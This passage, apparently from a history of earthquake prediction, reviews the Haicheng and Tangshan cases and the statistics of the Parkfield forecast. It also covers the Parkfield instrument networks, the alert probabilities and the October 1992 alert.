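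Chinese and American researchers then tried to find what distinguished these foreshocks from an ordinary swarm. Jones, Wang and colleagues (1982), in *The foreshock sequence of the February 4, 1975, Haicheng earthquake*, used six local stations to locate the shocks precisely and found a tight cluster that lengthened with time. Xu, Wang and colleagues (1981), in *The Foreshock Sequence of Haicheng Earthquake and Earthquake Swarm*, compared the sequence with several nearby swarms, none of which had led to a great earthquake. Both studies were retrospective. *Seismological Studies of the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake* (1982) looked for a criterion that would identify precursors and reported some possible indications that were "still very far from our eventual purpose".

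### The reception abroad

An American delegation had toured the Chinese program three months before the earthquake, a visit described in its report, *Earthquake Research in China*. The news therefore reached scientists who already knew the people involved. The USGS published an account that called the prediction "an extraordinary achievement". Popular accounts gave more space to the animals. The University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute described changing wells, restless livestock and snakes emerging in subzero weather, and asked whether Alaska could repeat the success. According to Johnson, a Chinese seismologist told a colleague from Caltech that watching animals was the best method so far.

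The timing helped researchers seeking money, because the dilatancy theory had already raised American hopes for earthquake prediction. Up to half of the 1977 national earthquake program's $30 million budget was for prediction, even though the Chinese methods had failed badly at Tangshan the year before. Johnson quotes Filson of the USGS recalling that people measured everything "from cockroach activity to radon emissions".

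### Tangshan

At 3:42 a.m. on July 28, 1976, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake destroyed Tangshan, an industrial city about 400 kilometers west of Haicheng. Officials had issued no warning. According to the government, at least 240,000 people died and 400,000 were injured. The Taipei Times (2006) reports other estimates of up to 650,000 dead.

There were many anomalies before the Tangshan earthquake. Peng lists cracks in the ground at Tongliao in March 1976, a coal mine collapse that spring, a bent well pipe at a mine in Tangshan in May, and oil spurting from disused wells to the south. Tongliao is 560 kilometers from Tangshan, and the oil wells are 164 kilometers away in another direction, so even someone who took every item seriously would have had trouble choosing a city to evacuate. Mines and oil wells also fail for reasons unrelated to earthquakes.

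Peng blames the chairman of an earthquake prediction meeting held in Tangshan from July 12 to 21. Delegates presented many short-term anomalies, but in Peng's account the chairman hurried back to Beijing to pursue a political career and told neither the State Council nor the Tangshan authorities of any danger. Peng also points out that a provincial government, which could give orders, led the preparations in Liaoning, while the group responsible for Beijing, Tianjin and Tangshan answered to the Seismological Bureau, which could not.

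Others have claimed that officials suppressed accurate predictions. Zhang Qingzhou, who interviewed many surviving experts for a book, told the Taipei Times that on July 14 a seismologist named Huang had submitted a written prediction of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more between July 15 and August 5. The window was narrow, but a magnitude 5 earthquake, hundreds of times more common than one the size of Tangshan's, would have fulfilled the prediction. *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings* (Li and Sornette, 2025) uses a catalog for the region around the Bohai Sea with 139 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more since the early 1900s, slightly more than one a year. If they were spread evenly over time, a prediction covering the whole region for 22 days would succeed by luck about 7% of the time. The true chance is lower because many were aftershocks. One such success would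 be mildly impressive, but if seismologists made ten independent predictions with a 7% chance each, the odds would be about even that at least one would succeed. Judging Huang's success would require knowing how many similar predictions Chinese seismologists filed and how the others turned out.

The disagreement extends to Qinglong, a county about 115 kilometers from Tangshan. According to its officials, a county representative heard at the July meeting that an earthquake was possible, the county warned its residents, and almost nobody there died although many buildings collapsed. In the 1990s, a United Nations program promoted this as a model of cooperation between scientists and local government. The warning may well have been real, but its effect is hard to establish because Qinglong was much farther from the fault than Tangshan. The low death toll would have to be compared with those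 of unwarned counties that shook about as hard. The officials' account also does not show that the anomalies were reliable, because a single case cannot establish how often such warnings were false.

Tangshan had no burst of foreshocks like Haicheng's, which is the clearest physical difference between the two earthquakes. Political turmoil may have made a warning less likely, but without foreshocks the scientists had only the kind of evidence that had not been enough to locate the Haicheng earthquake until the last few days before it struck.

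### Counting the alarms

The warnings that Adams and Peng describe give a partial record:

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Magnitude 5 to 6 around Beijing, Tianjin and the northern Bohai Sea, in 1974 or 1975 | Magnitude 7.3 at Haicheng in February 1975, well above the stated range |
| December 20, 1974 | Up to magnitude 5, Liaoning | Magnitude 4.8 two days later |
| Around late December 1974 | Two-day evacuation near Yingkou | False alarm |
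| January 28, 1975 | Large earthquake imminent, southern Liaoning, exact place unknown | Haicheng, a week later |
| February 4, 1975 | Earthquake within two days, Yingkou and Haicheng counties | Haicheng, the same day |
| July 1976 | No official warning | Tangshan, a miss |

Four of these warnings came within 46 days in one province, and three of them preceded the same large earthquake or a small one that scientists soon dismissed, so they are not independent successes. The list is also skewed toward successes because Adams was asking how the Haicheng prediction had come about. A false alarm in another province would not have come up, and there is no nationwide count of alarms, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated for the whole country.

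China could tolerate more false alarms than most countries. Adams noted that the government presented prediction as the people's own program, so the public blamed itself for failures and accepted disruption that would have caused anger elsewhere. Those conditions make frequent alarms easier to sustain, and the more alarms there are, the more likely it is that one will come just before a large earthquake. Tangshan also made some foreigners doubt the earlier success at Haicheng. Kenneth Hsü, a geologist in Switzerland, wrote to Peng that Haicheng was a story of "self-praise" by the Party. The archives show that Hsü overstated his case, since people did leave their houses before the earthquake. By 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *The highly uncertain art of earthquake forecasting* said that earthquakes had been successfully predicted but that the skill was still too uncertain to be trusted.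 Lucile Jones, who worked on both studies of the Haicheng foreshocks, said more bluntly, "We can't predict quakes," in Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*.

### Later searches for a signal

Some researchers still think the data held more information than officials used. Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley (2020), in *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes*, pooled nine kinds of anomalies, including changes in ground level, magnetism, radon and well water, and counted them over time. The count grew at an accelerating rate before both earthquakes. But Liaoning had added stations and observers after June 1974, and a growing network reports more anomalies even when the ground is behaving no differently. The researchers also could not estimate a false alarm rate, because they lacked comparable data from quiet periods.

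In a paper revised in 2026, Li and Sornette asked whether the two mainshocks were too large to belong with the other earthquakes around them. They call such an outlier a "dragon-king", an event that is both exceptionally large and the product of unusual circumstances. They argue that if a special process produces the largest earthquakes, it might make some of them more predictable.

They first grouped earthquakes into natural clusters by how densely they occurred, so that nobody had to draw a boundary by hand. Within each cluster, they fitted the Gutenberg-Richter law to the earthquakes below the suspected outliers and calculated

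T = m_max / Σ mᵢ

where m_max is the mainshock's magnitude and the sum covers the magnitudes used in the fit. They then simulated 10,000 catalogs that obeyed the law. The p-value is the share of simulations with a larger T than the real one, so a small value means that the law rarely produces a mainshock that stands out so much.

Li and Sornette compared each mainshock with the earthquakes before it, using local magnitudes of 7.4 for Haicheng and 7.9 for Tangshan. The p-value was 0.003 to 0.01 for Haicheng, depending on where the cluster's edge lay, and about 0.04 to 0.05 for Tangshan. With the moment magnitudes of 7.0 and 7.5, Haicheng's p-value hardly changes, at 0.009 to 0.014, but Tangshan's rises to between 0.11 and 0.14, too high to reject the ordinary law at the usual 5% level. Li and Sornette prefer the local magnitudes because the smaller earthquakes in the catalog use that scale.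 They also warn that few earthquakes preceded either mainshock, especially Tangshan, which may bias the comparison.

Another problem is that Li and Sornette chose these clusters because each contained a famous earthquake, and a place picked for its one huge earthquake will tend to look unusual. They also ran a trial, which they present as preliminary, on four other mainshocks, ranging from the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake in Japan to a magnitude 4.2 shock at an Icelandic geothermal site. Nearly every comparison again gave a p-value of 0.02 or less. A fairer test would include every cluster in a region, whether or not it had produced a disaster. Even a true outlier is not necessarily predictable, because T includes the mainshock's magnitude, which nobody knows until the earthquake has happened.

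## How the Parkfield forecast was calculated, 1979–1985

After the dilatancy theory lost support, the USGS concentrated its search for precursors on a short stretch of the San Andreas fault at Parkfield, a small ranching community about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Moderate earthquakes struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or about once every 22 years. If the next one was due in the late 1980s, seismologists could install their instruments before it struck.

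Parkfield lies between two sections of the fault that behave differently. The section to the northwest creeps by about 3 centimeters a year and produces many small earthquakes, but none known of magnitude 6 or more. The section to the southeast has been locked since the great Fort Tejon earthquake of 1857 and produces hardly any earthquakes. The stretch between them, which broke in 1966, is 20 to 25 kilometers long.

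### The case for a repeating earthquake

Bakun and McEvilly (1979) compared seismograms of the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes recorded at the same stations, 180 to 260 kilometers away. At Mount Hamilton, near San Jose, the two records matched for ten seconds. The shape of a seismogram depends on where a rupture starts, how it grows and the rock the waves cross, so the match implied that both earthquakes began at nearly the same point and in the same way. Both ruptures then spread southeast.

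A magnitude 5.1 foreshock also preceded each mainshock, by 17 minutes and 25 seconds in 1934 and by 17 minutes and 17 seconds in 1966. The two foreshocks matched each other too, and both started 1 or 2 kilometers northwest of the mainshocks. The fault bends by 5 degrees on the surface at this point. Bakun and McEvilly suggested that the bend stopped the foreshock but passed stress to the rock beyond it, which failed about 17 minutes later.

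The evidence for the other earthquakes was weaker. In *Recurrence models and Parkfield, California, earthquakes*, Bakun and McEvilly (1984) compared seismic moments, the quantity behind the moment magnitude scale. The 1922 and 1934 moments agreed to within 10%, and the 1966 moment was 20% larger, with an uncertainty of about the same size. No seismograms could locate the 1881 and 1901 earthquakes, so the comparison relied on reports of shaking and cracked ground. The 1857 date refers to foreshocks of the Fort Tejon earthquake, which probably began near Parkfield. Nobody reported feeling a foreshock in 1881, 1901 or 1922, so the 17-minute pattern is based on two cases.

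The case for a fixed rupture zone also relied on the shape of the fault. Seismologists thought the bend marked the zone's northwestern end and a 1-kilometer sideways step in the fault trace marked its southeastern end. Roeloffs and Langbein (1994), in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, report that more precise locations of small earthquakes later showed neither feature at the depths where earthquakes start. The Parkfield segment still behaved differently from adjacent parts of the fault, but geometry could no longer explain why the same 25 kilometers should break each time.

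### From six dates to January 1988

The intervals between the six earthquakes were 24.1, 20.1, 21.0, 12.2 and 32.1 years. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) gives their mean as 21.9 years. The first three intervals are close to the mean. The last two are far from it, but they add up to 44 years, about twice the mean. The 1966 earthquake therefore occurred about when it would have been expected if the 1934 earthquake had occurred in 1944.

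A common model of the time, the time-predictable model, could not explain this. It assumes that a fault always fails at the same stress, so the wait after an earthquake is proportional to how far the fault slipped in it. The 1922 and 1934 earthquakes apparently slipped by similar amounts, but the waits after them were 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh changed the assumptions:

- Plate motion loads the fault at a constant rate, equivalent to 2.8 centimeters of slip a year.
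- Every characteristic earthquake slips 60 centimeters and so relieves the same amount of stress.
- The fault must fail when the stress reaches an upper limit, σ₁.
- A nearby shock can occasionally trigger the earthquake early, once the stress has passed a lower level, σ₂.

At 2.8 centimeters of loading per year, the fault normally takes about 21 years to regain 60 centimeters. By 1934 it had regained only about 34 centimeters, but it slipped the full 60. That left it 26 centimeters further from failure than usual, so it needed 86 centimeters of loading, which takes about 31 years. An early earthquake therefore lengthens the next wait, and the sequence returns to its original schedule.

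Bakun and Lindh suspected that a magnitude 5.0 shock 55 hours before the 1934 mainshock had triggered it. They noticed that earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more were scarce after the 1934 and 1966 mainshocks and became common again from 1953 and 1975 respectively, and they speculated that the stress passed σ₂ at those times. However, isolated shocks of about magnitude 5 in 1939, 1956 and 1975 did not trigger a mainshock. The model had no rule for predicting which shock would trigger an early mainshock, and 1934 was the only example of one.

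If every earthquake except that of 1934 occurred at σ₁, their dates should fall on a straight line when plotted against their number in the sequence. Bakun and Lindh fitted the line

T = 21.7 I + 1836.2

where T is the date in years and I is the number of the earthquake, from 1 for 1857 to 6 for 1966. They skipped I = 5, the 1934 earthquake. For I = 7 the line gives 1988.0, the beginning of 1988.

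The standard formula for the uncertainty of a new point on a fitted line is

± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (7 − Ī)² / Σ(I − Ī)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the dates from the line, about 1.1 years, n is the number of dates, five, and Ī is the average of the earthquakes' numbers, 3.2. The square root is 1.48 because the forecast extends the line beyond the data. The factor t allows for the small sample. Five dates minus the line's two constants leave three degrees of freedom, for which t is 3.18 at 95% confidence. Multiplying s, the square root and t gives ±5.2 years, so Bakun and Lindh expected the earthquake before 1993.

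The model also ruled out a late earthquake because the stress could not exceed σ₁. The only uncertainty on the late side was when the fault would reach that stress. The forecast was therefore unusually easy to refute, since a long enough delay would show that both the date and the theory behind it were wrong.

The forecast's precision came almost entirely from omitting the 1934 earthquake. An earlier version of the paper also included a line fitted to all six dates, which put the next earthquake in the spring of 1983. The dates lie about 4.4 years from that line, so the same formula gives an uncertainty of ±16.6 years, and the forecast window would have extended to the end of 1999.

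Bakun and Lindh were more cautious in a note at the end of their paper, where they called the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited" because of the small sample. Another method gave them a 67% probability of an earthquake by the spring of 1993. A random (Poisson) process with the same mean interval gives 1 − e^(−8.2/21.9), or 31%, for the same 8.2 years. A successful prediction would therefore have been only modest evidence for the model, favoring the 95% forecast over the random process by about three to one. A miss would have counted against the forecast by about fourteen to one.

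### The official endorsement

The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council advises the director of the USGS on predictions. Lynn Sykes, one of the developers of the dilatancy theory, chaired it in 1984, and McEvilly was a member. Allan Lindh presented the forecast to the council in November 1984. *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Shearer, 1985) records a discussion mostly about how to use the forecast. One member saw a chance to educate the public, and another wanted an immediate decision as practice for a formal warning. Nobody in the recorded discussion questioned the omission of the 1934 earthquake.

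The council endorsed "the general aspects" of a prediction that a magnitude 6 earthquake would occur by 1988, give or take 4 years. It added that the rupture might continue southeast and grow to magnitude 7 or more. The version of the paper attached to the minutes gave a much narrower range of ±1.8 years, which Bakun and Lindh had obtained by doubling the typical misfit of 0.9 years. They had not accounted for the small sample or the extra uncertainty from extending a fitted line beyond the data. The published version corrected the range to ±5.2 years after the council had voted.

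At a July 1985 meeting, Bakun told the council that researchers did not understand why Parkfield's earthquakes were so repeatable. One possible explanation, Shearer reports, was that the neighboring sections of the fault had behaved steadily for a century. Bakun also said this might have changed, because a magnitude 6.7 earthquake near Coalinga, 40 kilometers away, had disturbed the area in 1983.

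California's evaluation council endorsed the forecast too. It was the first earthquake prediction that either panel had approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993). In April 1985 the director of the USGS announced a 90% probability of an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6.0 between 1985 and 1993. The state later mailed a brochure about the prediction to more than 122,000 households. The official prediction did not include the 67% estimate or the warning about the sample. In January 1986 a USGS magazine ran the headline *Parkfield Earthquake looks to be on schedule* (1986), although the expected date was still two years away and a quiet 1985 was consistent with nearly any model.

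### Other distributions, other chances

Without the special treatment of 1934, the usual approach is to choose a probability distribution for the intervals and ask what it implies about a fault that has already waited t years. The chance of an earthquake in the next Δ years is

P = [F(t + Δ) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

where F(t) is the share of intervals shorter than t. The denominator leaves out the intervals that the wait has already ruled out.

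In 1987 Stuart Nishenko and Ray Buland looked for a distribution of the intervals between earthquakes that would suit faults in general. No single fault had enough recorded earthquakes, so they divided each interval by the average for its fault and pooled the results from many regions. A lognormal distribution fitted fairly well, meaning that the logarithms of the intervals followed a bell curve. The standard deviation of those logarithms, called the "shape factor", was 0.21, so about two thirds of intervals fall between 81% and 123% of the typical one.

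James Savage of the USGS tested whether the distribution suited Parkfield by drawing artificial sequences of intervals from it. Only 2% of these sequences fitted the distribution as badly as the real intervals did. Fitting the distribution directly to the Parkfield intervals gave a shape factor of 0.35. The list of earthquakes was also uncertain, because no instruments recorded earthquakes in central California before 1898. Tousson Toppozada of California's geological survey searched historical sources and found two more shocks, in 1877 and 1908, that may have occurred on this part of the fault.

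Roeloffs and Langbein compared what these choices implied in October 1993, 27.3 years after the last earthquake. The table adds the ranges that follow from each shape factor and the result for a Poisson process.

| Basis | Typical interval | Shape factor | Range of about two thirds of intervals | Chance of an earthquake before 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled faults | 21 years | 0.21 | 17–26 years | 30% |
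| Parkfield's five intervals | 21 years | 0.35 | 15–30 years | 15% |
| Parkfield with 1877 and 1908 added | 12.9 years | 0.70 | 6–26 years | 9% |
| Poisson process | 21.9 years | – | – | 5% |

The third row is not strictly comparable with the first two, because the added shocks were smaller and may not have been characteristic earthquakes. The first two rows use the same typical interval, but their chances differ by a factor of two. With a small shape factor, a wait of 27 years is already unusual, so most of the remaining probability falls in the next few years. Another decade could easily pass without an earthquake if the shape factor is larger.

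Five intervals are too few to show which shape factor is right. If the true distribution is lognormal, a measured value of 0.35 from five intervals is compatible at 95% confidence with a true value anywhere from about 0.21, which describes a fairly regular fault, to 1.0, which describes one more erratic than a Poisson process. A single new interval can also change the estimate greatly. The first three Parkfield intervals give a shape factor of 0.09, and adding the next two raises it almost fourfold.

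The shape of the curve is uncertain too. After the 2004 earthquake added a sixth interval to the sequence, González, Gómez and Pacheco fitted five distributions to it in *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*. All five described the data well and gave similar chances for the first few decades after an earthquake, but they diverged for very long waits. The yearly chance eventually fell toward zero under the lognormal distribution, rose toward 100% under another, and leveled off at 13%, 26% or 38% under the other three.

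Ward and Goes (*How Regularly do Earthquakes Recur?*, 1993) worked around the shortage of data by simulating long earthquake records for the San Andreas system, allowing neighboring segments to affect each other. They concluded that large earthquakes recur less regularly than seismologists had thought and that the official probabilities should be lower. Their records were long enough for good statistics, but the regularity they found depends on the physics they put into the simulation.

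One weakness of these fits, which Bakun and Lindh's model avoids, is that they treat each interval as independent of the one before. They therefore ignore the fact that the longest wait at Parkfield followed the shortest. Northwestern University's *Forecasting earthquakes that get off schedule* (2023) describes a later model, developed by seismologists and statisticians, that uses the order and timing of all past earthquakes. At Parkfield, however, the evidence that one interval affects the next was a single pair of intervals.

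### Savage's objections

Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, argued that the Parkfield forecast depended on an explanation of the 1934 earthquake invented for the purpose, and that a "less-contrived" forecast would have given a probability of about 60%, plus or minus 20 points, for 1985 to 1992. Savage also criticized the pooled lognormal distribution, which a federal working group had used in 1988 to assign probabilities to the whole San Andreas system. The same reasoning would have given one segment in the Santa Cruz Mountains only a 5% chance of breaking before mid-1993, but it broke in October 1989.

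Two years later Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, added that even the official deadline was too late. The official margin of ±5.2 years allowed for both early and late dates, with 2.5% of the probability beyond each end. By 1985 it was clear that the earthquake had not come early, so Savage put the whole 5% at the late end. This lowers the multiplier in the formula from 3.18 to 2.35 and the margin from 5.2 years to 3.8, which moves the deadline to October 1991. Bakun and Lindh's hypothesis had therefore failed at the 95% level more than a year before the official window closed.

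Savage's main objection was that Bakun and Lindh left out the 1934 earthquake because its date did not fit. They did offer a physical reason for leaving it out, and their model required the long gap that followed it. But they built the model after seeing the intervals before and after 1934, so neither interval could test it.

A forecast made by the same method after the 1922 earthquake would have been a fairer test. A line through the first four dates puts the next earthquake in 1944, with a 95% margin of 9 years either way, but the earthquake came in June 1934, just outside that window. The same line puts the sixth earthquake in late 1965, within a year of the correct date, but a forecaster would have relied on it only after deciding that 1934 was an exception. The method would therefore have failed at the first opportunity to make such a forecast, yet under the early-failure rule that failure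 counted as support for the schedule.

Savage also argued that an earthquake in the near future would not vindicate the forecast, because simpler hypotheses would explain it better. The Poisson figure of 31% and Savage's own figure of 60% both support this. Many models that included the 1934 earthquake gave a substantial chance of an earthquake in those eight years.

### Whether a long wait raises the chance

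Davis, Jackson and Kagan (1989), in *The longer it has been since the last earthquake*, showed that the estimated chance of an earthquake can fall as the wait gets longer, contrary to what most people would expect. They used a lognormal distribution based on Parkfield's own intervals, but counted the current wait as evidence and averaged over the possible values of the mean and the scatter. They estimated a 34% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within five years and calculated that this chance would decrease with every uneventful year after 1988.

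Part of the effect comes from revising the estimates as the wait grows. A wait longer than the average suggests that the estimated average was too low or the estimated scatter too small, and raising either one lowers the estimated probability of an earthquake in the next few years. Sornette and Knopoff (1997) point out in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* that this happens even with a Poisson process if the rate has to be estimated from the data. Parkfield's five intervals took 109.5 years, an average of 21.9. By the end of 1992 another 26.5 years had passed, which raised the best estimate of the average to 136/5, or about 27 years.

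The rest of the fall in probability comes from the lognormal distribution's long tail. Once a wait is long enough to lie far out in the tail, the most plausible remaining intervals are much longer still. Sornette and Knopoff proved that a long wait increases the expected time to the next earthquake if the tail falls off more slowly than an exponential curve, and reduces it if the tail falls off faster. If the curve is exponential, as in a Poisson process, the wait makes no difference. Nobody can measure the tail from a few ordinary intervals, so the falling probability was partly a result of choosing the lognormal distribution.

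### The argument from stored strain

Roeloffs and Langbein called the falling probability paradoxical, since the plates kept moving and strain kept building. Surveyors had measured distances across the fault repeatedly since 1966. In July 1985, Paul Segall of the USGS compared two explanations of their data for the council: the 1966 rupture surface was either locked or slipping at depth without producing earthquakes. The measurements favored a locked surface, so the fault was accumulating strain that a later earthquake would release.

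Segall and Ruth Harris then calculated how long the fault would take to store enough strain for a repeat of the 1966 earthquake. They divided the seismic moment of that earthquake by the rate at which slip on the fault was falling behind the motion of the plates. Their most likely dates for the next earthquake were between 1984 and 1989, though it might not come until 1995. The range was wide because surveys at the surface cannot distinguish fast slip that starts deep in the crust from slower slip that starts closer to the surface. At the slip rate geologists preferred, 33 millimeters a year, the fault had stored enough strain by 1986.

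Wayne Thatcher and Segall calculated an even shorter time. They worked out how long steady plate motion would take to reverse each survey line's 1966 change in length, and the average was 12 years, plus or minus 2. By this estimate, the fault had fully recovered by about 1978 and had gone well past that point without breaking, so the amount of stored strain could not have set the date. A fault may need more stress than the last earthquake released, and the extra slip can go into a larger rupture or one that extends farther south.

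Other earthquakes could also have affected when the next Parkfield earthquake would happen. Calculations suggested that the Coalinga earthquake had pushed the fault near Parkfield slightly backward, which could have delayed the next earthquake by a year or two. But it had also reduced the pressure clamping the fault shut, which could have made the earthquake happen sooner. Which effect was larger depended on the friction on the fault, which nobody knew.

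The strain measurements supported the choice of Parkfield because they showed that the fault had built up enough strain for another magnitude 6 earthquake. The 1988 working group estimated a more than 90% chance of such an earthquake there by 2018, the highest for any segment of the San Andreas system. Roeloffs and Langbein reported general agreement that Bakun and Lindh's probability had been unrealistically high, but knew of no place where a magnitude 6 earthquake was more likely to be imminent.

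## Monitoring and false alarms at Parkfield, 1985–1993

Once the next earthquake had a predicted place and approximate date, the USGS and the state of California each put up $1 million for instruments at Parkfield. The researchers wanted to record everything that happened around the fault before, during and after a magnitude 6 earthquake, and hoped to issue a warning up to three days ahead. By the end of 1992, the USGS and 13 other institutions were running 21 networks designed to detect precursors, and ten more were in place to record the shaking and its effects. Roeloffs and Langbein knew of no other prediction study with so many kinds of instruments so close together.

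### What the instruments measured

Six of the networks could trigger an alert:

| Network | Size | What it measured | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismometers | 40 stations | Small earthquakes | Magnitude 1.0 |
| Creepmeters | 13 sites | Slip at the surface, using wires stretched across the fault | 0.01 millimeters |
| Borehole strainmeters | 6 sites | Squeezing and stretching of the rock | 1 part in a billion |
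| Wells | 10 sites | Water level | 1 millimeter |
| Magnetometers | 7 sites | Strength of the magnetic field | 0.25 nanotesla, about 1/200,000 of the Earth's field |
| Two-color laser | 18 lines | Distances of several kilometers near the fault | 1 millimeter |

Researchers took the laser measurements about three times a week, while most other instruments took readings every 10 or 15 minutes. Networks without alert thresholds measured radon, soil hydrogen, ground tilt and the electrical resistance of the rock, among other things.

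The designers of the Parkfield experiment expected the strongest precursors close to where the rupture would start, although Chinese and Soviet seismologists had often reported precursors hundreds of kilometers from an earthquake. The designers assumed the rupture would start beneath Middle Mountain, as it had in 1934 and 1966. Laboratory experiments on friction suggested that a fault slips slowly around the starting point before it breaks. Enough slow slip would deform the ground above, and the deformation could also change water levels, electrical resistance and the magnetic field.

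Two observations from 1966 supported this idea. Visiting Japanese seismologists noticed fresh cracks along the fault 12 days before the earthquake, and an irrigation pipe that crossed the fault broke about nine hours before it. Bakun and Lindh acknowledged that the cracks were "of uncertain origin" and that later California earthquakes had provided no further evidence of such slip.

The instruments could also miss slow slip. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake in October 1992, equivalent to about 20 centimeters of slip over one square kilometer of the fault, changed the strain at the nearest boreholes by no more than 20 parts per billion. If the same slip had taken two or three days, the strainmeters would have missed it, because their background noise is larger over longer periods. Strainmeters had already recorded nothing unusual before five moderate earthquakes elsewhere, so any slow slip beforehand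 must have been less than a few percent of the size of the earthquake that followed.

### The alert levels

The experiment had five status levels, rising from ordinary background activity through D, C and B to A. When a signal crossed a threshold, a computer paged the scientists on duty. They notified California's Office of Emergency Services of every alert at level C or above, but only an A alert led to a public warning. For a single earthquake beneath Middle Mountain, the thresholds were magnitude 1.5 for D, 2.5 for C, 3.5 for B and 4.5 for A. Two lower-level signals from different instruments could together trigger a higher alert.

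Each alert level corresponded to a probability that the expected magnitude 6 earthquake would strike within 72 hours: 2.8% to 11% for C, 11% to 37% for B, and at least 37% for A. The designers based the thresholds for earthquakes and creep on what had happened in 1966. The other networks had no records from before a Parkfield earthquake, so the designers set their thresholds so that signals would cross them at a chosen frequency. These signals were therefore rare, but nobody knew whether an earthquake was any more likely after one.

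### Where the 37% came from

Michael and Jones (1995), in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, reconstructed the calculation, partly from an unpublished manuscript. For an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more beneath Middle Mountain, it works out as follows:

1. Records from 1971 to 1984 gave a rate of 73.1 × 10^(−0.62M) earthquakes a year of magnitude M or more. For magnitude 4.5 this is 0.12 a year, or one every eight years.
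2. The designers assumed that half of Parkfield's mainshocks have a large foreshock. With a mainshock every 21.7 years, that makes 0.5/21.7 = 0.023 foreshocks a year.
3. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a 19% chance that a given earthquake is a foreshock.
4. About 79% of the mainshocks should follow within three days, which reduces the chance to 15%, or odds of 0.18 to 1.
5. Bakun and Lindh's model put the chance of a mainshock at 15% a year, 3.3 times the long-term average of 1/21.7. Multiplying the odds by 3.3 gives 0.59 to 1, a probability of 37%.

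More than half of the 37% therefore depended on the model that predicted the earthquake would come before 1993. The third step also mistakenly divides the number of foreshocks by the number of ordinary earthquakes instead of all earthquakes, so above about magnitude 5.6 the "probability" exceeds 100%. Allan Lindh, one of the plan's authors, revisited the calculation with Lim in *A Clarification, Correction, and Updating of Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Scenarios* (1995). They found that correcting this mistake alone would have lowered the 37% only to about 33%, and that a second small error cancelled it. They also pointed out that the original plan had described its probabilities as "order of magnitude estimates".

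Michael and Jones replaced the calculation with

P = FC / (FC + B)

where C is the chance of a mainshock in a three-day period, F is the share of mainshocks preceded by a foreshock of the observed size, and B is the chance of an ordinary earthquake of that size. They lowered C, using 10% a year instead of 15%, and raised B because moderate earthquakes had become more frequent since October 1992.

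Michael and Jones also lowered F. Two of Parkfield's last four mainshocks had a foreshock within one magnitude unit, whereas on average about 15% of mainshocks on similar California faults did. But even at that average rate, there would be an 11% chance of two or more of four mainshocks having such a foreshock, so they considered Parkfield's record too weak a reason to treat it as special.

After these changes, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake implied a 13% chance of a mainshock if the calculation covered only the few kilometers around the 1966 foreshock, 7% for the original alert area, and 4% for the whole Parkfield stretch. They preferred the widest area because seismologists knew the precise starting points of only two of the six earthquakes. Their 1998 paper, *Seismicity alert probabilities at Parkfield, California, revisited*, again found lower probabilities than the original plan.

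Lindh and Lim calculated an 18% chance that the expected mainshock would follow a magnitude 5 earthquake near the 1966 starting point. Michael and Jones had obtained about 25% for the same magnitude in their smallest area, so the two teams' methods gave fairly similar results. The choice of area mattered far more. For the whole Parkfield stretch, only an earthquake of magnitude 5.9, about as large as the expected mainshock, would have given a 25% chance.

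### The alert of October 1992

At 10:28 p.m. on October 19, 1992, the magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck beneath Middle Mountain. The USGS notified the state of a B alert 18 minutes later and raised it to an A alert six minutes after that, according to the USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994), a review by an outside working group. In 1934 and 1966, the mainshock had followed its foreshock by 17 minutes. At the same interval, a mainshock in 1992 would have struck at 10:45, a minute before the first notice.

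The notice gave "a significant likelihood" of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours and mentioned a magnitude 7 as much less likely. The state passed it to seven counties that night. By Wednesday morning the chance of an earthquake in the time remaining had fallen to 15%, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), and by Thursday morning it was about 5%. The alert expired on Thursday night without a larger earthquake.

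Two sociologists from Colorado State University arrived during the alert and did more than 27 interviews in 13 towns. *Social Response to the First "A" Alert of the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Fitzpatrick and O'Brien, 1992) describes fire departments parking their engines outdoors, schools holding drills and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant halting fuel transfers. The region's main electric utility did almost nothing, reasoning that it could not know in advance what would need repair. Senior fire and police officers generally called the alert a useful drill, while many of their subordinates considered it a nuisance.

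People reacted most strongly in Coalinga, where an earthquake had wrecked much of the town in 1983. The fire chief sounded the civil defense siren, and stores ran out of bottled water and batteries. People elsewhere took the alert seriously but mostly carried on as usual. Those who had felt the magnitude 4.7 earthquake were more likely to prepare. In Parkfield, which had 34 residents, so many reporters and officials arrived that their equipment overwhelmed local communications.

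Fitzpatrick and O'Brien found no sign that people regarded the alert as crying wolf. But their interviews were informal and unrepresentative, and the researchers left five days after the alert expired, too soon to see how people would react to a series of false alarms.

Researchers also checked earlier records for signs of the magnitude 4.7 earthquake itself. Between October 1 and 4, creep had accelerated directly above the earthquake's starting point, the water in a well had dropped 13 centimeters, and two small earthquakes had followed at nearly the same spot. But the creepmeters had recorded eight similar sequences since 1988, and earthquakes directly beneath the instruments had followed only one of them. If the records had begun that autumn, the October changes would have looked like an impressive precursor.

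### Counting the alerts

By 1993 the experiment had produced one A alert, four B alerts, 42 C alerts and 109 D alerts, none of which preceded a magnitude 6 earthquake. Under the USGS's rules, only the A alert counted as a false alarm because the lower levels did not warrant a public warning. "We don't even really consider it an alert," a state official told the Los Angeles Times when a C alert began in April 1991.

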